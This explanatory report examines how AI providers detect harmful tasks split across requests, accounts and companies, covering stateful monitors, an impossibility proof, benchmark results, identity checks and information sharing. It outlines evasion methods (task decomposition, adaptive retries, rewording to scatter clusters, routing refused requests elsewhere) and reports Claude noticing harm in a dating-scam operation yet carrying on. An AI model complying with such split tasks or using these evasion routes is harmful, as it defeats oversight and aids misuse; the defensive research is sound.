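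A monitor that reads the whole conversation can connect requests that look harmless separately. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on simulated conversations in which a user led an AI agent through a harmful task in small steps. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. One that read only the agent's latest message flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that read everything up to that point flagged 96%. The simulated users weren't trying to evade the monitor, though, so a determined attacker would probably be caught less often.

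Starting a new conversation removes that context. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful goals in three ways: all the parts in one message, the parts one by one in a single conversation, and each part in a separate conversation. The average success rate rose from 18.7% to 26% and then to 37.4%. An attempt counted as a success if another AI model judged that it had produced at least half of what the goal required. Splitting the task made little difference with two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment measured the safeguards that came with the models, but a separate monitor that starts over with each conversation would lose the same context.

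A provider can recover this context by keeping records for each account, as Isak and Dressman propose. Their method assumes that an attacker uses only one account, and it can also fail when many people share one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that judged those messages together would have mixed up the customers' separate projects. In another case, Anthropic found that Moonshot had spread almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude across 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

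A provider has to compare accounts with each other to find one person behind many of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that groups related transcripts from different users and sends the few suspicious groups to a language model for closer review. This monitor caught distributed cyberattacks earlier and more often than a comparable one that judged each transcript separately. An attacker who worked hard to disguise the tasks could still complete some of them.

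Ordinary users also resemble one another, which limits what such comparisons can achieve. A homework deadline, for example, can send hundreds of students to a chatbot with the same problems. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns that copy a model's abilities by questioning it from many accounts. When a provider can't link the accounts, it can detect such a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Suppose an innocent group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in some share of weeks. Then:

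chance of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ share of weeks with a false alarm ÷ share of weeks with an innocent lookalike

If harmless traffic that looks identical to the campaign appears in one week in ten, and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week in a hundred, no test can detect the campaign more than 10% of the time.

In tests on real chat records, Khilar's monitors caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. But the attacker's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in those tests, and Khilar found no usable monitor for shares of 2.5% or less. A split task is probably even harder to find than a copying campaign, because it may take only a handful of requests, which need not resemble one another.

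When several companies' models are involved, each company has only its own part of the evidence. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude over two weeks in April 2026. It used another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any exchange with Claude, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app. In a few cases Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude carried on. The studio divided the work deliberately, though perhaps more for convenience than for concealment. Most of its accounts ran through reseller networks, which Anthropic often detects by looking for account abuse instead of reading conversations.

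Companies sometimes connect an actor's activity across providers later. Anthropic published a report exposing an influence operation, which OpenAI credits with enabling it to link the operation to an actor it had disrupted in 2024.

When a user runs a model on their own machine, AI companies have no record of its use. Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that companies would no longer be able to monitor them. This has only partly come true, because some attackers seem to reach open-weight models through resellers, which may keep records.

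### Two situations with the same log

A better monitor cannot fully solve this problem, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove for a single service. Their argument depends on the difference between two kinds of group:

- A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they came from the same account.
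- An *access coalition* is the party that receives the answers and can combine them, such as one person or a team.

A coalition can use many accounts, and many coalitions can share a single account, as they did with the reseller's. The service can observe only groups of activity that it can link together, but the potential for harm depends on what each coalition has collected.

Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to three requests, A, B and C. Each is harmless alone, and innocent people ask for each of them too. The service has this log:

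| Time | Account | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | New account 1 | A |
| 9:20 | New account 2 | B |
| 9:45 | New account 3 | C |

Three strangers may have asked one question each, in which case nobody can complete the task. Or one person may have opened all three accounts and now have everything. Any rule that reads only the log must treat these two situations alike:

1. When A arrives, the log is the same in both situations, so the rule makes the same decision.
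2. The log still matches when B arrives, because the earlier request and the decision on it were the same. The rule again makes the same decision.
3. The same reasoning applies to C.

If the rule allows all three requests, the attacker can complete the task. If it blocks one of them, it also blocks an innocent stranger's request in the other situation. Choosing at random doesn't help, because each decision has the same probability in both situations. Blocking everything would prevent the harm but wouldn't reveal whether there had been an attacker.

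Analyzing the same log further doesn't help either, because the service would compute the same risk score, summary or model's draft answer from it in both situations. To tell the situations apart, the service needs information from outside the log, such as proof that the three accounts belong to one person.

Real logs often contain clues, such as similar wording or timing. Sun and colleagues let the defender use all such clues, and their proof applies when the clues don't reveal who is combining the answers. The proof doesn't show how often real attackers leave no useful clues.

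### When a useful defence exists

A provider needs a rule that stops most attacks and blocks few innocent people, which doesn't require certainty about each request. Whether such a rule exists depends on how the innocent people arrive.

The service has a useful defence if innocent requests come from groups it recognises. For example, if all the innocent requests for B come from established customers and the attacker is a newcomer, the service can answer B for them and refuse newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' data, a rule like this stopped every attacker who tried only once and blocked about 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same things.

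If innocent users look as new as the attacker, the service can only decide how often to refuse everyone. It does best by refusing whichever necessary part the fewest innocent people ask for, since the attacker needs all of them. For an attacker who tries each part once, the result is:

lowest possible attack success = 1 − (innocent requests blocked ÷ innocent requests the service would have to block to stop every attack)

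Suppose innocent people ask for A 40 times, B 10 times and C 25 times. To stop every attack, the service would have to refuse all 10 innocent requests for B. If it could block only 1% of the 75 innocent requests, or 0.75 on average, attacks would still succeed at least 92.5% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every attack in this way meant blocking 17.5% of the matching innocent requests. With a 1% limit, attacks would succeed about 94% of the time.

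Repeated attempts remove the favourable case. To stop someone who keeps trying, the service has to refuse every attempt, and innocent people whom it refuses will also try again and be refused again. If R is the number of attempts, β the share of innocent requests the service blocks, and d the share of innocent users it would have to turn away to stop every attack, then:

lowest possible attack success = 1 − β ÷ (d × [R − (R − 1)β])

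With recognisable innocent groups, d is about 0.8%. If β is 1%, the lowest possible success rate is zero for one attempt, 37% for two and 92% for sixteen.

This increase depends on counting every refusal separately. If the provider instead counts innocent users who never get an answer, the formula gives the same result for any number of attempts. But the formula assumes that attackers retry in the same way as innocent users, and attackers can adapt. They learn from each decision what the provider allows, while the provider doesn't find out whether a block was justified. If every part of the task has some chance of getting through on each attempt, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get them all. The provider can prevent this only by always refusing at least one necessary part, including to innocent users whose requests look the same.

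### What happened in the experiment

Sun and colleagues tested actual defences on synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks. To qualify, a task had to meet several conditions:

- The protected service refused it as a whole.
- A local model without refusals couldn't complete it alone.
- The service answered each part when it arrived separately.
- The answers worked when combined.

Of 491 candidates, 262 qualified. The researchers then used AI models to write innocent requests for the same pieces of code, and checked that the answers provided the same functions. The main benchmark contains the 91 tasks for which every part had at least ten of these matched requests. These tasks have 365 parts and 11,393 matched requests.

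A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched innocent requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within those limits. The table shows some results on the main test tasks when the attacker had one attempt at each part.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Groups similar requests from all users | 100% | 0% |
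| Judges a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Compares requests with a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the limit) |
| Knows exactly which part each request supplies, and adds up all users' requests | 0% | 22.3% (over the limit) |

For comparison, the researchers calculated that a monitor would stop every attack and block no innocent requests if it knew who was combining the answers. On 11 families of tasks that the researchers hadn't used to tune the defences, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt, and all of them when the attacker had two.

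Five of the eight scoring methods were good at separating requests for parts of the task from ordinary traffic, scoring about 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the monitors could not reliably tell an attacker's requests from innocent requests for the same thing. Some seemed able to until the researchers removed a standard introduction that appeared only in the artificial innocent requests.

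### How far the result applies

The tasks were chosen because they could be divided, so the success rates don't apply to harmful tasks in general. Almost half of the candidates failed because the pieces of code didn't work or didn't fit together. The benchmark also can't measure how often attackers split tasks this way, or how many innocent people ask for the same things as an attacker.

The monitor's results depend heavily on the number of innocent people. When there were only as many innocent requests as attack requests, the running-summary monitor stayed within the limits and reduced attack success to about 40% on the first attempt. With five attempts, attack success rose to 84%.

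The 1% limit is stricter than it may appear, because it counts only innocent requests for the same functions. In one of the tests, these made up 0.061% of all innocent traffic. A policy that stopped every attack by blocking about a quarter of these innocent requests would have blocked about 0.016% of innocent requests overall. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring against all innocent traffic makes a disruptive policy look minor, since the people it affects may need those answers for their work. But a provider might accept that disruption to prevent a catastrophe. The most cautious closed models already refuse many legitimate biology questions. Broad blocking is therefore more realistic for a few dangerous areas of biology than for everyday programming, where refusals would affect many more people.

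The results also don't fairly test every existing monitor. Sun and colleagues adapted several published designs to use only the requests, and four of them used a small 2-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy that groups similar requests, based on the monitor from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, blocked nothing at its calibrated setting in this test. A stronger judge, or one that could also check what an agent had done, might catch more, but it still couldn't distinguish two situations if all the evidence it saw was the same.

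### From one service to several companies

Sun and colleagues studied a single service that can't link its users, so applying their result to several companies is an inference, though a simple argument supports it. Suppose one company receives A, another B and a third C. Their three monitors are equivalent to one monitor that has the combined log but uses only one company's records for each decision. The proof covers every rule that reads the combined log, including rules that ignore most of it. So, if nothing else connects the requests, three companies that don't share information can't do better than one service that receives all three requests.

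In one respect, a task spread across companies is harder to detect than one spread across accounts on a single service. A single service could solve the problem by reliably identifying the person behind each account. If three companies each did this, none would know that the same person had also used the other two unless they compared records.

Spreading a task across models also makes more work for the attacker, who needs access to several services. One of them may refuse its part or lack a model that can do it, but a refusal stops the task only if the attacker can't get that part done elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may already use different models at different points in their work, so many probably have the necessary accounts.

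### What splitting doesn't hide

Sun and colleagues' proof doesn't cover parts that are harmful by themselves, as many parts of real tasks may be. A single provider can also detect attackers who have divided up the work. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 that had broken its attacks on about 30 organisations into small, seemingly innocent tasks.

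A provider can uncover a much larger operation by investigating one suspicious request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other AI companies affected.

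The developer regained access within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, so Anthropic would no longer receive the kind of request that had exposed the platform. Anthropic still learned of the change, probably because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code.

Someone with a capable unprotected model can run the plainly harmful parts of a task on their own machine, so providers' monitors will have fewer requests to check as open-weight models improve.

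## How much do monitors with memory catch?

In simulations, monitors that remember earlier conversations caught roughly 65% to 87% of attacks split across many requests or accounts. Monitors without memory caught fewer on the same traffic. But misuse is so rare that most flags on a real service would still be against innocent people.

Researchers report a monitor's recall, which is the share of misuse it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent use it flags. Neither number means much alone. For example, a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags all innocent use.

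### From one conversation to a group

The stateful monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) handles each request to an AI agent in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the current conversation and scores how suspicious it looks, from 0 to 1. An ordinary monitor stops here.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
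3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of related conversations from all users. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations.
4. The monitor escalates the request if it looks suspicious by itself, or if its cluster has built up enough suspicion.
5. A language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious earlier conversations, and allows or refuses it. The provider can then investigate the accounts involved.

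The fourth step adds weak signals together. Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores total more than 2. Four accounts with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 would all get past an ordinary monitor, but their total of 2.2 would trigger a review.

Clusters also keep the search fast. If a service has a million earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, each new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The average cost is then:

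cost per request = ordinary monitor + comparison with cluster centres + (share of requests escalated × cost of a review)

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested how well individual Claude models could find attacks when given the full record. Recall fell by about half when the attacks were rewritten so that only a comparison between sessions would reveal them, even though the record fitted easily within the amount of text the models could read. A memory limited to the 50 most suspicious fragments held up much better. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, so it supports the general idea of a short, ranked memory better than any exact figure.

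Each step has its own costs:

| Step | Delay | Money | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the conversation | Short, on every request | One call to a small model | The provider can delete the text afterwards |
| Embed and match it | Very short | Grows with the number of clusters | The provider keeps a numerical summary |
| Remember suspicious cases | None for the user | Storage | The provider keeps text from many customers |
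| Escalate to a stronger reviewer | Noticeable, on few requests | A call that covers several conversations | A model reads different customers' text together |
| Investigate | Hours or days | Staff time | People may read the conversations |

### The May 2026 test

The researchers built attacks in which a weaker model directed GPT-5.2 through separate accounts to solve hard computer security exercises. They scattered the resulting conversations among harmless ones, mostly with coding agents and web assistants. For each harmful conversation, they included either 10 or 100 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations.

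An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. A harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
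| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Memory raised recall by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points at similar false positive rates. With more harmless traffic, its clearest benefit was that the monitor disturbed fewer innocent users. To catch 85% of attacks, the monitor without memory had to disturb twice as many innocent users as the one with memory.

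The ordinary monitor did surprisingly well even though it saw only one conversation at a time, partly because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. A monitor with an independent 7% chance of refusing each request will refuse at least one request in a 20-request attack about 77% of the time. But the attacker can try again from another account, so a catch is most useful if the provider then finds the related accounts. A stateful monitor helps with this because it has already collected likely candidates.

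The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, attackers in the cases slowest to be detected (the 99th percentile) completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the ordinary monitor. The researchers counted a missed attack as detected at its end, so the reduction of almost a third reflects both fewer misses and earlier detection.

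About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. The few that went to the second reviewer took longer.

Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changes in wording could scatter one attack over several clusters, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to search several related clusters and rank the evidence in each. They also found that memory helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try many variants of it, even when they switch accounts.

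### Matching requests without accounts

The May monitor groups whole conversations. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a harder setting, in which the provider sees single requests in a mixed stream and has no reliable information about who sent them.

TwinGate produces two embeddings of each request. One captures its literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even when they are about different subjects, and to keep harmless requests away from them. TwinGate then applies three rules in order:

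1. If the request is almost identical in meaning to an earlier one, it gets the same decision as before.
2. Otherwise, if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.
3. Otherwise, TwinGate allows it.

The first piece of an attack usually gets through because the monitor has nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came on average at position 2.65, after the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring three matches before TwinGate blocked a request reduced recall from 77% to 51%.

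TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals in a collection of 3.62 million requests, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the May study's, which is over ten times higher, because TwinGate's is a share of requests and the May study's is a share of conversations. If each request had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation with 15 requests would have about a 3% chance of at least one.

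TwinGate needs little compute because its two models are small. On four graphics processors, it handled over 1,700 requests a second, while the filters that used full language models handled about 200 or fewer on the same hardware. TwinGate took less than 300 milliseconds on 99% of requests. A provider can run it while the main model is still processing the request, so users may not notice any delay.

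Memory is a tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte processor could hold six million requests, which is about an hour of traffic at 1,700 a second. An attacker could wait longer than that between pieces. TwinGate can merge similar old requests into one entry, and it lost little accuracy when its memory held only one entry for every four requests. Larger databases would extend the period further but also keep information about customers for longer.

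### Monitors that read in sequence

A simpler kind of stateful monitor judges each new message in a conversation together with all the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight versions in 2025 that use a cheap language model. In the TwinGate study, a monitor of this type with a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%. The test put it at a disadvantage, because most of the recent requests in a stream of mixed traffic come from other users.

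Pramod and colleagues gave such monitors a fairer test in October 2026. Their benchmark has about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. Some involve tasks that a user has split into steps. Others involve prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations, and harmful ones in which the agent refuses. Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark tests memory within a conversation but not whether monitors can link accounts.

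Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, recording whether each one raised a flag and when it first did so. They defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. A flag before the window interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything wrong, and a flag after it is too late to prevent the harm. The table shows results for harmful tasks split into steps, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

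| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by a first model | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User messages and tool results so far (a version of Chen and colleagues' monitor) | 94.4% | 13.6% |

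The monitors had high recall, but their timing was poor, almost entirely because they flagged too early. This is less damaging than it sounds, because many early flags fell on preparatory steps. Allowing four extra messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. A provider worried about a catastrophe might welcome an early warning, but for someone whose legitimate project involves similar preparation, an early flag is a false alarm.

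What the monitor judged mattered more for prompt injection. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation did no better than chance, while one that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of cases. But with most models, monitors that judged the latest action also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. These flags may help a provider find people seeking harmful assistance, but they take up reviewers' time with requests the agent has already refused.

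Rereading the whole conversation after every message also takes a lot of computation. If a conversation has 70 messages of equal length, a monitor that does this processes about 35 times as much text as one that reads each message once. Providers can reduce the computation by saving intermediate calculations or checking less often.

### What rare misuse does to the numbers

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Take a hypothetical service with one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 85% recall and a 2.5% false positive rate:

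- true flags: 100 × 0.85 = 85
- false flags: 999,900 × 0.025 ≈ 25,000

Only about one flag in 295 is correct. If there were 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, as in the easier version of the May test, about three flags in four would be correct. At 100 to one, about one in four would be. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the number of harmless conversations per harmful one differs.

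A second review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the second reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 98% of the false ones:

| | True flags | False flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 85 | 25,000 | 1 in 295 |
| After the second stage | 76 or 77 | 500 | About 1 in 8 |

If a person then spends ten minutes on each remaining flag, the work takes about 96 hours instead of almost 4,200. However, the second reviewer misses eight or nine more cases, on top of the 15 that the first stage missed. The benefit also depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If it flags the same innocent conversations and clears only 80% of the false flags, 5,000 of those remain and only about one flag in 66 is correct.

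The false positive rates in the May study already include the decisions of its second language model, so the extra review in this example would have to come from a stronger model, a person or better evidence about the accounts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, which Anthropic measured on real traffic. The filter has no memory across conversations. Its first stage reuses calculations that the main model has already made, so it adds almost no computation. During December 2025 this stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals in a million exchanges. The system needed about one fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version that ran a larger classifier on every exchange.

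The first stage only escalates to the second, so the provider can make it very sensitive without refusing many people. The same arrangement could work for groups of accounts, but the second stage would need to see several customers' conversations. The 0.05% figure doesn't measure how many flags were correct, since nobody knows which real users meant harm.

If only one flag in 295 is correct, a flag is usually a better reason to look closer than to block someone.

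### Keeping the records

A monitor can't compare a request with earlier ones unless someone has kept them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the company's 30-day retention rule. Anthropic automatically deletes the records after 30 days unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Customers with agreements that Anthropic would store nothing could use them only with older models.

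Some businesses objected to the data retention requirement because they handle sensitive information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from it. The change is more gradual than the headline suggests, because Anthropic is introducing the replacement system in phases from autumn 2026. The system lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and Anthropic's standard terms continue to apply to other customers.

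OpenAI is testing a different approach, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it is meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data, and to send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Both approaches could reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring a single customer. Linking an attack across several customers is harder, because some information from each of them has to be collected in one place, and information that reveals less is harder to match.

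### Why these results don't contradict the impossibility proof

These monitors succeed when something connects the pieces of an attack and separates them from innocent requests. In the May study, the pieces came from security exercises, while the harmless conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so similar subject matter helped identify conversations that belonged to the same attack. TwinGate had a similar advantage. Its harmful goals came from safety benchmarks, while its harmless requests came from general collections, after its designers had removed anything a safety filter flagged.

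Similarity no longer helps when innocent people ask for the same pieces as an attacker and nothing reveals who will combine the answers, which is the case covered by Sun and colleagues' proof. When the researchers added such innocent requests, TwinGate either stopped no attacks or blocked a large share of ordinary traffic.

### From simulated to real traffic

The proportion of harmful conversations is the clearest difference between these tests and a real service. In the May study, attacks were harder to separate from the background when there were 100 harmless conversations per harmful one than when there were 10. The hypothetical service above has almost 10,000, so it is generous to assume that the monitor keeps its 85% recall and 2.5% false positive rate.

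Real users also include security professionals, teachers and students who do exercises that the May study's policy treated as misuse. The researchers chose that policy to get realistic attacks and do not recommend refusing such exercises in practice. A real provider would have to allow many of them, which would make the remaining attacks harder to identify.

Other differences favour the provider. The May monitor relied on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and current models would probably judge the evidence better. Many real attackers are also careless, and a provider can use payment details, network addresses and patterns of account creation, which the simulations mostly left out.

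The comparisons between monitors are therefore more likely to carry over than the percentages. A provider could get better estimates by running a stateful monitor silently on real traffic, as Anthropic did with its two-stage filter, and adding simulated attacks. The real traffic would show how many people the monitor flags. The share of simulated attacks it caught would give an estimate of recall, at least for attacks the testers had thought of.

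## Could providers verify users or pool what they see?

OpenAI and Anthropic already check the identity of people who want help with sensitive security work, and the big American AI companies warn each other about threats. But to recognise a split task, a company needs evidence from outside its own log about who is collecting the answers, and neither practice provides much of that yet. Without relying on the developers of closed models, hosting companies could monitor how their customers use open-weight models, and DNA suppliers and software makers can obstruct the harm itself. Any of these measures is much more useful if it still works when the attacker does part of the task on a local model.

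### Checking who the user is

Sun and colleagues, who proved that a log alone isn't enough, suggest adding other evidence or controls, including reliable links between accounts, barriers to creating new identities, and control over how people use the answers. Identity checks can provide the first two. If a provider knows which person is behind each account, it can add up that person's requests across all their accounts.

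Identity checks also make it harder for attackers to keep trying if each new account requires another person's passport. Attackers need many attempts to learn which requests get through. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who learned from which requests the service allowed and blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

OpenAI and Anthropic use their strictest checks for trusted access, which lets people they have vetted do sensitive work they block for ordinary accounts. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of its own scheme.

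| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and research into new flaws | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defensive work, including checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
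| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for that | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done this kind of work recently. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

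The companies also have to stop attackers from using someone else's approved account. Anthropic has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. Since 1 September 2026, individuals in OpenAI's programme have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic's Defense Access customers must replace their API keys, which work like passwords for software, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will not be able to use long-lived keys.

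How much a user gains from approval depends on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often several models responded to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, responded to 1.5% of them with its filters on and to 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%. Sol's refusals therefore came almost entirely from its training. Blue may still help with the more routine defensive work OpenAI designed it for. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, however, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else.

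### Who gets in, and who doesn't

By September 2026, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Neither company's programme terms include how many applicants it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often the checks turn away legitimate professionals.

Honest users appear to face refusals and delays. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work after it approves a user. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has delayed the Red Team reviews.

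Some organisations may be refused for reasons unrelated to their own honesty. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved businesses also take on legal risk. OpenAI's contract terms for its programme require a business to cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if anyone uses the business's credentials in breach of the rules, without the usual limit on what the business might owe.

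OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Even if OpenAI were right about 99.9% of the organisations it approved, two of the 2,000 approvals would be mistakes.

A bigger weakness is that trusted access restricts only what ordinary accounts can't get. Someone splitting a task can use an unverified account to ask closed models for the parts that look harmless. To connect these requests, a provider would have to verify its ordinary customers too, which would exclude people without suitable documents and attach a legal name to everyone's questions about their health, finances and politics. Even then, the provider wouldn't know about the same person's accounts at other companies.

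Providers can sometimes avoid having to verify users by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer doesn't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. This works for jobs with a predictable output, but not for a researcher who needs to ask open-ended questions.

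### What companies tell each other

The main channel between American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony to Congress, its director Meserole (2026) listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave) and dangerous capabilities. The list doesn't mention customers' conversations.

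In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no figures and no example of members connecting one person's accounts at different companies. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

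What sharing can achieve depends on what the companies share.

| Shared information | What it could reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as email addresses, payment details and network addresses | That one person probably has accounts at several companies | A wrong match could get an innocent person banned everywhere |
| Incident reports | How a known attacker worked | They arrive after the event |
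| Conversation content | Whether requests to different companies fit together | It exposes innocent customers' private text to competitors |

Sharing conversations would be the most intrusive option, and it wouldn't be enough on its own to reveal a task split between providers. A combined log that left out who sent each message wouldn't show who was collecting the answers. Account indicators could connect the messages to a person, but they don't show what the person is making. Providers would need both the conversations and the account indicators for the same person.

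Providers could protect most customers' privacy by comparing conversations only when an account already looks suspicious, but this would miss someone who splits a task well enough that none of their accounts looks suspicious. To find that person, providers would have to match accounts that nobody suspects, which means comparing most of their customer lists.

Competition law makes pooling information difficult because it limits what rivals may tell each other about their customers and plans. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked with its members' lawyers to set the agreement's scope. The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust rules. Companies can more easily justify sharing details of one suspected attacker than exchanging customer lists to look for attackers.

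Providers already share information after they discover misuse. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and it told the other affected AI companies about the biology platform it uncovered in May. A commercial threat may have pushed cooperation further. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to exchange methods for detecting companies that copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for corporate buyers that cites Bloomberg. Those methods could also help find other customers who use many accounts, though copying a model takes far more requests than a typical split task.

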